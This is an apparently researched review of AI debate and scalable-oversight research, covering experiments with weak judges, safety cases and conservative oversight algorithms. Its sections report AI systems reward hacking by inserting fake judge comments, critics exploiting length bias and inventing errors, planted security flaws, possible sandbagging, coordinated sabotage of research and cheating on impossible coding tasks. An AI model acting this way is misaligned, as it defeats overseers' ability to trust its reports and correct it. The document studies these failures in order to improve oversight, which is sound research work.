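Irving agreed with Barnes and said that later experiments on overseeing AI systems had been too weak to detect the problem. Both wanted more experiments with people. Barnes preferred to use well-trained judges who engage deeply with each question, and to test whether the method is very reliable rather than whether it beats a baseline by a statistically significant margin. Jacob Pfau, who also took part in the discussion, suggested asking debaters whether a textbook uses one theorem to prove another. Only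 the debaters would see the textbook's proof. A dishonest debater could offer a different but correct proof, so the honest one would have to explain which proof is more natural. It is unclear what independent evidence for that would look like.

Two other exchanges were about assumptions that a better protocol would still need. One commenter asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't. Irving replied that the theorem assumes both have the same knowledge and abilities, as two copies of one model might. If Alice is much stronger, she may be able to hide a flaw that Bob can't assign a sensible probability to.

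Charlie Steiner asked about human bias. If people rate pleasant claims as probable and unpleasant ones as improbable, Alice can choose subclaims that exploit this. Bob can predict the biased verdict, but his probabilities may then contradict one another, and Alice earns a reward for pointing that out. Irving conceded that systematic bias is a big issue. He was especially worried about using such methods to supervise AI systems that do safety research, because people like to be optimistic about new safety schemes.

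### An attempt to train it

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) report what they describe as the first full test of the protocol with trained language models. They used Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, multiple-choice questions about long passages, and larger language models in place of the human judge. They trained Bob after every batch of debates to make his probabilities more accurate, and Alice after every fifth batch to earn a higher reward.

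Neither Alice nor Bob learned much. In the smallest model, Bob's accuracy stayed at around 60 per cent, Alice's reward was mostly negative, and she hardly behaved differently from the untrained model. The larger models showed no clear progress either. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter model, Alice's subclaims had little to do with the claims they were supposed to support, and Bob's probabilities were all close to 50 per cent.

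Guan and Hou blame this result on a mismatch between the theory's incentives and what models can learn through training, and don't regard it as a refutation of the theory. They argue that scale alone doesn't explain the failure. But their experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations, because the models were small, the debates were shallow, and the smallest Alice model received at most 20 updates. Bob also trained on the judge models' verdicts about his subclaims instead of on the payoffs in the theorem. Guan and Hou did not measure obfuscation, because the debaters had not learned to make coherent arguments.

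## Do experiments show weak judges rewarding stronger systems correctly?

An experiment on debate needs a judge who cannot settle the question alone and an answer key to check the verdict against. Most researchers have weakened the judge either by hiding a text that the debaters can read or by using a less capable model as the judge. They also need to know how well the same judge would have done without a debate, and studies disagree partly because they choose different comparisons.

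### Hidden pixels and hidden stories

Irving and colleagues ran the first test in 2018. As the judge, they trained a small neural network to recognise handwritten digits from six pixels, and it was right 59.4 per cent of the time when the pixels were random. Two programs that could see the whole image then took turns revealing pixels to the judge, one arguing for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one. The judge's accuracy rose to 88.9 per cent. Neither program could misreport a pixel, so the experiment tests only whether an honest choice of evidence beats a misleading one.

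Later experiments used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long stories. The debaters could read the story, but the judge saw only the passages they quoted. In 2022, debates of one or two turns did not significantly improve people's accuracy. In 2023, Julian Michael and colleagues used skilled human debaters, and their judges were right 84 per cent of the time after a debate, compared with 74 per cent after hearing from a single adviser. Debates between copies of GPT-4 did not show the same benefit.

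In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues found that debates between language models could also make judges more accurate. After a debate, model judges scored 76 per cent and human judges 88 per cent, compared with 48 and 60 per cent for judges with neither the story nor a debate. Judges also became more accurate as the debaters became more persuasive, as one would expect if the truth is easier to argue for than a falsehood.

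The same year, Zachary Kenton and other Google DeepMind researchers extended the comparison to mathematics, programming, logic and images. When the judge could see the whole problem, debate did not reliably do better than the judge answering alone. In the QuALITY experiments, a debater could win by quoting a sentence the judge had never seen, so the gains there may come more from finding evidence than from exposing bad reasoning.

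### The adviser who has to lie

The single adviser in the 2023 experiment is called a consultant, and the set-up is called consultancy. The consultant argues for one answer, and the judge can ask questions before deciding. The researchers assign the consultant's answer, and half the time it is wrong.

Assigning the consultant an answer to defend can make debate look better than it would if the consultant chose. Suppose a judge accepts the consultant's answer 90 per cent of the time, whether or not it is true. The judge will be right 90 per cent of the time when the consultant defends the correct answer and 10 per cent of the time when it defends the wrong one. If the consultant is assigned the correct answer half the time, the judge will be right 50 per cent of the time overall. If the consultant chooses its answer and is correct 80 per cent of the time, the judge will be right 74 per cent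 of the time. A debate that gets this judge to 70 per cent is therefore 20 points better than consultancy with assigned answers, but 4 points worse than consultancy with chosen answers.

In his talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Michael said that the AI judge in earlier work believed the consultant about 90 per cent of the time. Recchia and colleagues discuss a 2024 finding that, with judges this gullible, a stronger consultant lowers accuracy because it is more convincing when it is wrong. People also make a different kind of mistake. Zhang and colleagues note that many errors in the human consultancies of 2023 happened because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence.

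*Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) tried to correct for this with a better-calibrated judge and with debaters that practised against copies of themselves. According to Michael, debate was still the only method in which a stronger debater made the judge significantly more accurate. The best alternative was to show the judge a separate argument for each answer, with no replies between the two sides. Some of debate's benefit may therefore come simply from hearing both sides.

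Making a consultant defend wrong answers is still a useful stress test, since a deceptive system would defend them without being told to. But most current models usually aim to answer correctly, so the test exaggerates how badly developers would do today without debate. Several recent studies instead use open consultancy, in which the model argues for its own answer.

### A critic for code and puzzles

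To train a system, a judge has to label the system's own answer correctly, which is a slightly different task from choosing between two answers. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested this with nothing hidden from the judge. A model wrote an answer and argued for it, another copy of the model said whether it agreed and why, and a weaker model decided whether the answer was correct. This was compared with open consultancy, the same procedure without the second copy. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, which require working out a rule from a few example grids and applying it to a new one.

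Elasky and colleagues scored the judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to performance on correct and incorrect answers, so a judge cannot score well by approving everything. If 70 per cent of the answers are correct, such a judge is 70 per cent accurate but has a macro-F1 of 41 per cent.

| Debater and judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 from adding a critic | Right verdicts that the judge checked for itself, without and with a critic |
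|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Programs | +14.0 points | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 points | 88% → 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 points | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Programs | +1.4 points | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Programs | −0.2 points | 67% → 53% |

The critic made a significant difference for the first three pairs but no detectable difference for the other two. Where it helped, the share of wrong answers that judges approved fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, and they rejected about as many right answers as before. Approving fewer wrong answers is the more valuable kind of improvement for training, because a system learns from every wrong answer that earns a reward. But the size of the effect depends on the wording of the instructions. With a simpler prompt, the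 gain for the first pair fell from 14.0 to 7.3 points.

Elasky and colleagues think a critic helps if it is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checks what it says. In the last two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge often just summarised the critic's opinion. Every debater model was better at checking than at solving, including those in the two pairs that did not benefit, so this advantage was not enough. Five pairs are too few to confirm the explanation, and the researchers acknowledge that they can't fully separate it from differences in general ability.

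In the three successful pairs, the judge scored within 3 points of the critic. The judge gained little beyond the critic's skill, and relying on the critic in this way is safe only if the critic is honest. These critics had no reason to be dishonest, because they were free to agree with the answer and both sides could win. The experiment therefore tests whether a weak judge can use good criticism, but it can't test whether refuting a lie is easier than telling one, or whether the labels would stay accurate if a system were trained on them.

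### When the debaters are much stronger

Debate is meant for systems far more capable than their judges. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how oversight changes as this gap in capability grows. They used Elo ratings, a system from chess in which a player rated 400 points above another should win about ten games out of eleven. They gave each model one rating as a judge and another as a debater, then compared both with its general rating on Chatbot Arena.

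The debaters argued opposite sides for three rounds, on 20 questions from each of four datasets. On TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions, more capable models were better judges, but more capable debaters were no better at persuading the judge to choose the wrong answer. Engels and colleagues think this follows naturally from having an opponent, presumably because a more capable model also argues the true side better. Two of the other datasets gave similar results, and on the last one capability made little difference to how well models judged or debated.

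This is less encouraging than Khan's result, in which more persuasive debaters made judges more accurate. Khan's group selected arguments for their persuasiveness, whereas Engels and colleagues only gave their debaters instructions. Their 20 questions per dataset may also be too few to reveal a modest benefit. The judges' improvement is hard to interpret because better models know more and might have answered more of these questions correctly without a debate.

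Engels and colleagues then estimated how often a chain of overseers would succeed. In the chain, a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which oversees the next once it has earned trust, and the chain succeeds only if every link does. For a total gap of 400 points, and with the best number of links, they estimated a success rate of 51.7 per cent for debate. The estimates for their other three games, which included finding a backdoor that another model had hidden in a program, were between 9.4 and 13.5 per cent. The rates generally fell as the gap widened.

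Debate had the highest success rate of the four games, but the comparison is misleading because a judge guessing at random is right in half of all debates between two answers, while a random player almost never wins the other games. At a gap of 400 points, debate is barely better than guessing. That estimate is also an extrapolation, because the strongest and weakest models in the study were only 274 points apart.

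The study offers weak evidence that better debaters don't become better at deceiving a judge. It also suggests that a judge may fall too far behind the debaters to be useful. The models had no training in debate, so the study can't show what they would learn to do to win.

### Debate as a training reward

A judge that looks accurate before training can fail during it, as the earlier example of one bad answer in a thousand showed. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) tests whether debate prevents this failure. RLAIF is reinforcement learning with an AI system in place of the human judge, and reward hacking means raising the reward by exploiting the judge's mistakes.

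The researchers trained a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style mathematics problems. A smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged whether each final answer was correct and stayed the same throughout. The researchers had the true answers, but in the main experiment they used them only to measure the results. In the baseline, the trained model played Alice, who wrote a solution. The judge read it and voted eight times, and Alice's reward was the share of votes in her favour. In the debate version, the same model also played Bob, with different instructions, and trained in both roles. Bob wrote a critique before the vote, and his reward was the remaining share of the votes.

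Without Bob, Alice's reward kept rising while her accuracy peaked and then declined. She learned to insert fake comments from the judge or from Bob, and was doing so about 90 per cent of the time by 30 per cent of the way through training. The judge also became more superficial, and its written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

With Bob, the judge's verdicts remained accurate for much longer and Alice's accuracy stayed near its peak. She peaked at 74.7 per cent on new problems, compared with 72.6 per cent in the baseline, which used the judge alone, and 77.3 per cent when the researchers rewarded her for matching the true answers. Debate thus closed about 45 per cent of the gap between the baseline and training on the true answers. The gain at the peak is small, but avoiding the later decline matters more, because developers without an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

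The size of the effect is uncertain. The comparison rests on three baseline runs, four debate runs and one run with true answers, and Kenton and colleagues say that their statistical method makes the result look more certain than it is. They also cut the learning rate to a quarter for debate and used only about half of each batch to train Alice's solutions, so slower learning may explain some of the delay in reward hacking.

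Accuracy under debate levelled off about 40 per cent of the way through training, below what was possible with the true answers. When Kenton and colleagues matched earlier versions of Alice and Bob against later ones, Bob seemed to stop improving even sooner, after about a quarter of the training. They don't know why progress stopped. In a further experiment, Bob learned to classify solutions fairly well when he was rewarded for doing so correctly himself, but improved only slowly when he was rewarded for getting the judge to reach the correct verdict. The judge may have been too inconsistent to learn from, or too hard to persuade. Debate relies on a debater who knows the truth being able to convince the judge of it, which was evidently difficult even in mathematics.

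Bob could exploit the judge too. In early trials without a word limit, his critiques became very long and he won almost every debate, because the judge was biased towards longer arguments. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this but left little room to explain a subtle mistake. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead players to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. They discuss a similar experiment from the same year in which the solver became more accurate while the critic learned to win with spurious objections. That experiment used easier problems, which the starting model could already mostly solve, and Kenton and colleagues think this is why the other team limited the model's reasoning. Their own experiment used harder problems and more capable models.

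The same experiments give evidence on whether a judge does better with smaller pieces. Kenton and colleagues had Alice set out her solution in short numbered steps, without a critic. Her accuracy peaked lower and fell faster than in the baseline, perhaps because following the format took effort away from the mathematics. Showing the judge two solutions and asking which was better also led to faster reward hacking.

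### Is it enough to have a critic, or does the critic need training?

Arcadia Alignment, which researches AI oversight, found a cheaper way to imitate debate training. The group had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 50 solutions to each question, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 replies to each critique. It could then strengthen either side by picking the text that a weaker judge scored most in that side's favour. Each question required more than 50,000 texts and cost about $500, so the main experiment covered only 28 questions.

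On programming problems, selecting the solutions the judge liked best lowered accuracy. Adding a critic reversed this, but selecting the most damaging critiques had no clear further benefit. By contrast, Kenton and colleagues found in preliminary trials that a critic that did not train alongside Alice was no better than no critic, and sometimes worse.

Selection can only find tricks that fool the judge if the model already uses them occasionally, and it finds them separately for each question. Reinforcement learning can develop a new trick over thousands of problems and use it on all of them. Kenton and colleagues suspect that this is why skill at exploiting the judge carried over to new problems more easily than skill at mathematics did. A fixed critic cannot adapt to such a trick. The results could also disagree because Arcadia Alignment's experiment was too small to detect a modest benefit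 from a stronger critic.

Findings also differ on whether it helps for debaters to reply to each other. Elasky and colleagues found that replies hardly ever changed the verdict. Arcadia Alignment found that a reply to the critic improved accuracy on programs and puzzles but reduced it on formal proofs. Kenton and colleagues saw no benefit with their usual judge. When they weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its answer to fewer than 50 words, a reply from Alice made its verdicts more reliable. With this judge, Bob often invented errors or quotations, which Alice could correct. Replies may have made so little difference in the study by Elasky and colleagues because its critics got no reward for attacking a good answer.

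### People and models with mistaken beliefs

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) studied belief bias in 507 people and several language models. They wrote pairs of true and false statements about ten topics in science and technology, such as supersonic aircraft, and arranged for about half of the human judges to start with a false belief about the topic. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then debated each pair in three turns of up to 100 words.

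| Judge | Accuracy before the debate | Accuracy after the debate | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% | Yes |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | Yes |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% | No |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | Yes |

People's accuracy improved by 16 percentage points, but it started below the 50 per cent expected from guessing, so more than half of the improvement only brought it up to that level. In a separate group that heard from a consultant, accuracy fell from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent. The two groups finished about 9 points apart, a difference that could easily be due to chance with roughly 100 people in each condition.

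An earlier experiment, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), also supports the finding that debate helps people. Debate raised human judges' accuracy on claims about COVID-19 from 63.2 to 70.1 per cent, while their accuracy was about 60 per cent after consultancy. The advantage was largest among people whose beliefs matched the mainstream view, who scored 15 points higher after a debate than after a consultancy. About half of that difference arose because consultancy lowered their accuracy, which fell from 65.5 to 52.6 per cent when the consultant disagreed with them. A consultant free to choose its answer would presumably have misled them less often.

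The results for model judges are more mixed than Carro and colleagues' title suggests, since GPT-5.2 improved. They also appear to conflict with Khan's, in which debate helped model judges a lot. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate works best when it gives the judge missing information. Khan's judges could not have known what was in the hidden story. Most of the models in the newer study already knew the facts, so debate could add little and might mislead them. In other runs, the researchers told the models to hold false beliefs, but also to revise them if they heard good reasons. A judge that kept its false belief may have been following the first instruction.

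Carro and colleagues also tested whether groups of judges make fewer mistakes. When they grouped people's verdicts and took the majority, accuracy rose from 43.1 per cent before the debate to 62.5 per cent after it. Discussing the debate afterwards did not raise accuracy further. Among model judges, panels of seven did no better than panels of three. In panels of three copies of the same model, a judge who alone had the right answer abandoned it 25.8 per cent of the time, while a judge who alone had the wrong answer corrected it 17.7 per cent of the time. Panels of different models showed the reverse pattern, but the researchers had also given those judges different personalities, so it is unclear which change was responsible.

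This study tests fairly directly whether debate can overcome a judge's prior beliefs. But its debaters weren't trained against these judges and didn't know their beliefs. It therefore measures how often ordinary false arguments mislead people, and a debater that had learned what a particular judge gets wrong might mislead that judge much more.

### From answer keys to research and values

In the theory of debate, the judge decides one small claim at the end of a long dispute. In the experiments described here, the judge reads the whole exchange and rules on the whole answer, so they don't measure how accurately a judge would decide the small claims. The physics debates of 2020 did narrow each dispute to a small claim, and obfuscated arguments appeared in those debates.

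Debating a story hidden from the judge makes the honest debater's job unusually easy, because the answer is in the text, a short quotation may be enough to prove it, and the judge can trust that the quotation is real. In research, the evidence on whether a method works may be spread across dozens of papers, none of them decisive. Ought's film-review experiment showed that short quotations can also mislead people when the meaning depends on the whole text.

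In mathematics and programming, a judge can often check a claim by calculating or by running through an example. Kenton and colleagues expect persuasive or flattering arguments to be harder to tell from sound ones on subjective questions, which can't be checked by calculation. Their mathematics task may have been harder than it needed to be, though, because the judge had to decide whether the final answer was correct. After finding a flaw in the reasoning, it might still have had to solve the problem itself.

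Elasky and colleagues hope that a critic could help with research by pointing out, for example, that an experiment has a confound, meaning some other factor that could explain its result. This seems plausible, and a judge may be able to assess such an objection once somebody has raised it. Researchers could test this with proposals for experiments whose results are now known. The experiments would have to have finished after the models' training data ends, or the debaters might remember the outcome. Even then, the outcome would be only a rough guide to which proposal deserved the reward, because an experiment's success depends on chance as well as design.

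Questions of value lack even this rough guide. Two people may agree on what a new railway will cost and how many minutes it will save, and still disagree about whether to build it. An experiment could measure whether debate brings a judge closer to the verdict of a chosen group, such as people who have studied the question for a month, but the result would depend on who was in the group.

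## How much error can an oversight scheme afford?

An overseer doesn't have to be perfect if the mistakes that get through are rare and easy to repair. A developer could estimate how often people misjudge the system and how much harm those mistakes might do, then use the system only where that harm is tolerable. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) make this kind of argument in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting.

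The imagined system is somewhat better than people at AI research and works inside the company that built it. One copy runs in a datacentre with no outside connection. Developers send it a question that would take people one or two weeks to answer. It works for perhaps 12 hours and sends back a paper, and the developers then reset the datacentre. A second copy discusses ideas with them but cannot run code. Questions about values are excluded. The main danger is that the system sabotages the research, for example by faking results.

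### From good play to safe use

The argument has four claims:

1. Training has taught the system to play the debate game almost as well as possible.
2. A system that plays this well is wrong in at most a small share of cases, e₀.
3. Continued training keeps its error rate below a slightly higher limit, e, while it is in use.
4. A system with error rate e cannot do unacceptable damage in this setting.

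These are error rates of the system, whereas ε limits the errors of the people who judge it.

The first claim fails if the system holds back. A debater might avoid a winning argument to keep training from reinforcing it. Buhl and colleagues don't know how to rule this out and call it a major gap.

Human error affects the second claim. Debate again stands in for a procedure that is impractical to run, in which simulated human judges rule on every possible line of argument. Debate has to give nearly the same answers as this procedure, and the procedure has to give true ones. Buhl and colleagues expect random errors to average out during training. For systematic errors, the case needs a limit on how far people's judgements depart from the truth and another on how far the model that simulates people departs from their judgements. In mathematics, researchers can compare people's verdicts with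 known answers. Elsewhere they can look for known biases, but would miss unknown ones. It is also unclear how low the error rate must be. Buhl and colleagues expect good human judgement to be among the hardest parts of the case to secure.

People could judge every subclaim correctly and still accept a false conclusion. A debater might use "safe" to mean "passed the tests" in one subclaim and "will do no harm" in another. Judges who each see only one subclaim would not notice the switch. Questioning a saved copy of the debater can expose it, but the sketch relies on prover-estimator debate, which has no such step.

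For the third claim, the developers keep holding debates about the system's answers and actions, and keep retraining it on the results. Let L be the most harm that one decision can do, k the number of decisions between retrainings, and T the total number of decisions. Apart from constant factors, Buhl and colleagues suggest that the total loss, compared with a perfectly aligned system, could be at most

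Lk√T + Le₀T

The first term is the loss from adapting to new conditions, and the second is the loss from errors that training never removes. If T grows a hundredfold, the first term grows tenfold and the second a hundredfold, so the loss per decision settles at about Le₀. Continued training can correct a system that has drifted, but it keeps rewarding whatever the judges systematically get wrong. The setting has to tolerate those errors, and the fourth claim covers this requirement.

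### Mistakes that people can undo

Suppose a system makes 10,000 decisions, each with an independent 0.1 per cent chance of being wrong. On average, it will make ten mistakes. If each mistake wastes £500 of computing time, the total cost is about £5,000 and the developers can run the work again. If any one mistake would do irreversible harm, the chance of avoiding that harm is about 1 in 22,000.

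Many cases fall between these two, because serious harm takes several bad actions. To make sabotage harder, Buhl and colleagues would train a copy of the system to check each finished paper, hold several debates about the paper, and use the paper only if it passes every debate. Since nobody knows where the reward is wrong, they assume that every remaining error does as much damage as it can. The question is then whether the system can make enough errors in one run to cause serious harm.

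How much error an oversight scheme can tolerate depends on how the errors are spread. Suppose each run consists of 1,000 actions and the average error rate is again 0.1 per cent. The errors might be independent, or the system might make none in 99 runs and get 10 per cent of its actions wrong in the hundredth.

| Bad actions needed for serious harm | Chance per run if errors are independent | Chance per run if errors all fall in one run in 100 |
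|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 1% |
| 3 | 8% | 1% |
| 10 | About 1 in 9 million | 1% |

If it takes ten bad actions to cause harm, an oversight scheme is very well protected against scattered errors but has almost no protection against errors that occur together. Errors might cluster because one run relies on a kind of experiment that people always misread, or because the system saves its errors for an occasion when they matter.

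Resetting the datacentre is meant to stop errors from building up across runs. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that copies of the same model might still coordinate without communicating, because they would reason alike. A system could also gradually mislead people over many papers using only true statements.

When a single action can do irreversible harm, the fourth claim is false and retraining comes too late to support the third. Buhl and colleagues hope that people are less likely to miss more serious errors. That seems reasonable for an action such as deleting every backup, but less convincing for a subtle flaw in a safety study, which looks minor until somebody acts on the result.

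They conclude that the argument is not strong with current techniques. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises research on alignment safety cases more generally for departing from practice in established safety-critical industries. Engineers in those industries use a safety case throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards, whereas alignment researchers have mostly used it to justify a system that already exists.

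### Training on the questions people judge well

Developers could try to avoid bad judgements altogether by rewarding the system only on questions that people judge reliably. They would then depend on the system to generalise, which means behaving equally well on the other questions.

Training a system on a task people can score, in place of one they can't, assumes that the skill will carry over, as *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) explains. Suppose developers want a system to design an experiment that reveals whether a model is honest. People cannot score such designs reliably, so the developers train the system to predict the results of existing honesty tests instead. It may learn a lot about how models behave, but if the existing tests measure honesty poorly, skill at predicting them may be little use for designing a better one. Somebody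 still has to be able to judge the designs to find out whether the skill has carried over.

The same rewards could also teach a system different behaviors. A system that gives true answers earns the same reward as one that gives whatever a careful person would accept, on every question that careful people get right. The two behave differently only on the questions that the developers left out of training.

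Language models write well even though nobody can define good writing, but this may not show that skills carry over from tasks with clear answers. Bowkis and colleagues argue that people are fairly good judges of writing, so human feedback probably taught the skill directly. They suggest testing generalisation on questions that only specialists can judge. It would be encouraging if a system trained on laypeople's reliable verdicts also did well on these questions. Developers would still have to assume that the system generalises in the same way to questions that specialists cannot judge.

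### Falling back on a safe default

An overseer who is unsure about an action could refuse to allow it. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) turns similar caution into an algorithm. The algorithm measures how much a group of overseers' ratings of an action differ from their ratings of a safe default, such as doing nothing, rather than measuring uncertainty directly.

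An agent proposes several actions, including the default, and rates the usefulness U of each. Weaker overseers then score them all. The penalty Δ for an action is the sum, over all the overseers, of the difference between their score for that action and their score for the default. The system takes the action with the highest value of

U − λΔ

where λ is the level of caution. Suppose an action has a usefulness of 0.9 and a penalty of 0.5, and the default has a usefulness of 0.2. With λ at 1, the action is worth 0.4 and the system takes it. With λ at 2, it is worth −0.1 and the system falls back on the default.

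After each action, somebody observes the loss ℓ, which ranges from 0 (no harm) to 1, and the system adds η(ℓ − α) to λ. Here α is the average loss the developers are willing to accept, and η sets how fast the system adjusts. If α is 5 per cent and η is 0.1, an action with a loss of 1 raises λ by 0.095 and a harmless action lowers it by 0.005, so 19 harmless actions offset one action with a loss of 1.

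Overman and Bayati prove that after n actions the average loss is at most

α + ((λ* − λ₀)/η + 1)/n

where λ₀ is the starting level of caution and λ* is a level at which the system always chooses the default. If λ₀ is 0, λ* is 0.9 and η is 0.1, the excess over α is at most 10 percentage points after 100 actions and 1 point after 1,000. This holds for any sequence of situations, even one that an adversary picks. It requires that the default does no harm, that somebody observes the losses, and that the overseers' scores distinguish every other action from the default.

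In the main experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three fixes for each of 300 real programming problems, using a different amount of effort for each fix. The researchers secretly told it to put a security flaw into about half of the most thorough fixes. Ten copies of a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored each fix after seeing a few random files from the project. The default was the lowest-effort fix, which never had a planted flaw.

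| Target for flawed fixes | Flawed fixes chosen | Problems solved | Problems solved by a random mix with as many flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the default | 0% | 12.0% | 12.0% |
| 1% | 1.3% | 13.0% | 12.4% |
| 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% | 13.5% |
| 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% | 15.0% |
| 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% | 18.5% |
| No oversight | 55.0% | 29.0% | 29.0% |

The share of flawed fixes stayed close to the target, as the theorem predicts. The last column, calculated from the first and last rows, shows the average result of choosing at random between the default and the most thorough fix for each problem, taking the thorough one just often enough to produce the same share of flaws. The algorithm solved only about one to four more problems out of 300 than this. So most of the algorithm's performance seems to have come from the feedback about past flaws, while the overseers were not much help in telling flawed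 fixes from sound ones. One reason may be that the penalty counts any difference from a minimal fix, and a thorough fix differs from a minimal one whether or not it has a flaw.

The method did better in a text-based adventure game. With a target of 15 per cent, the rate of avoidable ethical violations was 12.7 per cent, compared with 21.5 per cent without oversight. The agent scored about as many points with oversight as without it.

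In the programming experiment, the algorithm learned after every choice whether the fix was flawed, because the researchers had planted the flaws. Overman and Bayati show that the guarantee still holds when feedback arrives late or contains random noise. Systematic error is more damaging. If people notice only half of the harm, the system can keep noticed harm at 5 per cent while actual harm is 10 per cent. If the overseers share a blind spot and score a harmful action almost the same as the default, λ has to be very high to stop it, and at that level the system will also refuse most harmless actions.

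The guarantee also applies to the average loss. One disaster in 10,000 actions is an average loss of 0.01 per cent, which would meet even the strictest target in the table. Overman and Bayati say that the method is not well suited to very rare catastrophes and should work alongside checks on individual actions.

### Raising the allowance until work stops

Irving suggested setting ε, the share of the judge's answers that Bob can overrule, by raising it until progress stops and then lowering it slightly. He expects developers to need the same approach for other safety settings that make a system less capable.

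Suppose useful work stops when interference reaches 4 per cent, so the developers choose a setting of 3 per cent. If people misjudge 2 per cent of the relevant questions, Bob can correct every mistake. If they misjudge 5 per cent, he cannot, and no setting is both safe and useful. The developers would choose 3 per cent in both cases, because the procedure measures how much interference the work can tolerate and assumes that people's real error rate is lower.

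The procedure also requires somebody to recognise when useful work has stopped. This is easy when the task is to make a program run faster, but in safety research the same fallible people have to decide whether the work is making progress.

### Research that people judge badly

Bowkis and colleagues, most of whom also wrote the debate safety case, examine a plan in which AI agents do a growing share of the research into making their successors safe. At each stage, people and agents estimate the probability that the next model is scheming, meaning that it pursues a hidden goal. If the probability is low enough, the company deploys the model, which then helps to assess the one after it.

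They assume that the agents are not trying to sabotage anything, and argue that the estimates could still be disastrously wrong. Much of the research involves tasks with no clear standard of success, where human judgement is systematically flawed. For example, somebody has to decide how much an experiment on a small model deliberately trained to misbehave shows about a far more capable one. Even routine work such as writing test code involves many small decisions like this.

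Human researchers make these mistakes too, but Bowkis and colleagues give four reasons why mistakes by AI agents would be harder to notice. Training for human approval leaves behind the errors that people miss. Agents may also make mistakes that no person would make, so reviewers don't look for them. For instance, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested. Some solutions may depend on arguments that people cannot follow. Finally, agents that share weights and training data are likely to share errors. The paper's introduction adds a fifth reason: a safety estimate may draw on a much larger body of research, with complicated correlations between findings that are hard to spot.

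The evidence for this is mostly indirect. Bowkis and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45 per cent of impossible coding tasks. Researchers caught that behaviour, and the paper says many current errors are fairly easy to catch. The claim that later errors will be harder to catch is a prediction, although it fits what happens when a system trains against a flawed judge.

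Science often recovers from bad judgement because later experiments expose it. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible medium called the aether, until an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory in 1905 led them to give it up. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note by a member of UK AISI's alignment team, explains that safety research may lack this remedy because the most direct test is often the most dangerous. Giving a new drug to a patient is more informative than trying it in a petri dish, but the patient may die. Similarly, researchers cannot deploy a misaligned superintelligence, observe the catastrophe and then correct the training.

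This undermines the other ways of tolerating error. We can recover from a single failed experiment in the sealed datacentre, but we might not recover from a wrong decision to deploy the next model. The algorithm that adjusts its caution after each loss would adjust too late to prevent this one. Refusing to deploy remains a safe default, but it means giving up whatever useful work the model would have done.

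A reader of the note replied that AI progress has been rapid but continuous, with small gaps between models. If that continues, what developers learn from one model should mostly apply to the next, and they may find errors while those errors still do little harm. Researchers disagree about whether progress will be continuous, and the note leaves the question open.

Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, is more hopeful about empirical alignment research. He thinks that much of it looks like normal science, which people have a good record of evaluating. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) gives this view some support, since it studies ten failures that benchmarks or automated auditing tools can measure, but it says the results may not extend to open-ended research that is hard to supervise. Bowkis and colleagues could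 accept all of this, because their main concern is deciding afterwards what the measurements imply about a more capable model.

### Ten reviews with one premise

Suppose a new model passes ten safety reviews. A safe model always passes a review, while a dangerous model has a 10 per cent chance of passing each one. Before reading the reviews, the developers think the model is equally likely to be safe or dangerous.

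If the reviews' errors are independent, a dangerous model would pass all ten only once in ten billion, and the developers can be almost certain the model is safe. But suppose all the reviews rely on the same theory of how models behave, and would pass a dangerous model only if that theory is wrong. Then they either all pass the model or all fail it, and after ten favourable reviews the probability that it is dangerous is still about 9 per cent, the same as after one.

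Partial overlap is nearly as bad. If the shared theory accounts for half of each review's 10 per cent chance of error and the rest is independent, the probability of danger after ten reviews is about 5 per cent, and further reviews based on the same theory will hardly reduce it.

The uncertainty reported in each review may be honest, so a judge who examines the reviews one at a time has nothing to object to. The mistake is in combining them as if they were independent. Resetting the datacentre between reviews doesn't make them independent, because every run can start from the same theory.

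Bowkis and colleagues argue that existing oversight protocols, including debate and recursive reward modelling, have no satisfactory way to combine such evidence. In ordinary debate, the parts of an argument logically support its conclusion, but here each part is a probability, and the links between the parts may be unknown. Prover-estimator debate partly addresses this, since Bob gives a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims. However, he can allow for a shared premise only if he suspects there is one, and for ten reviews he would have to consider 1,024 combinations.

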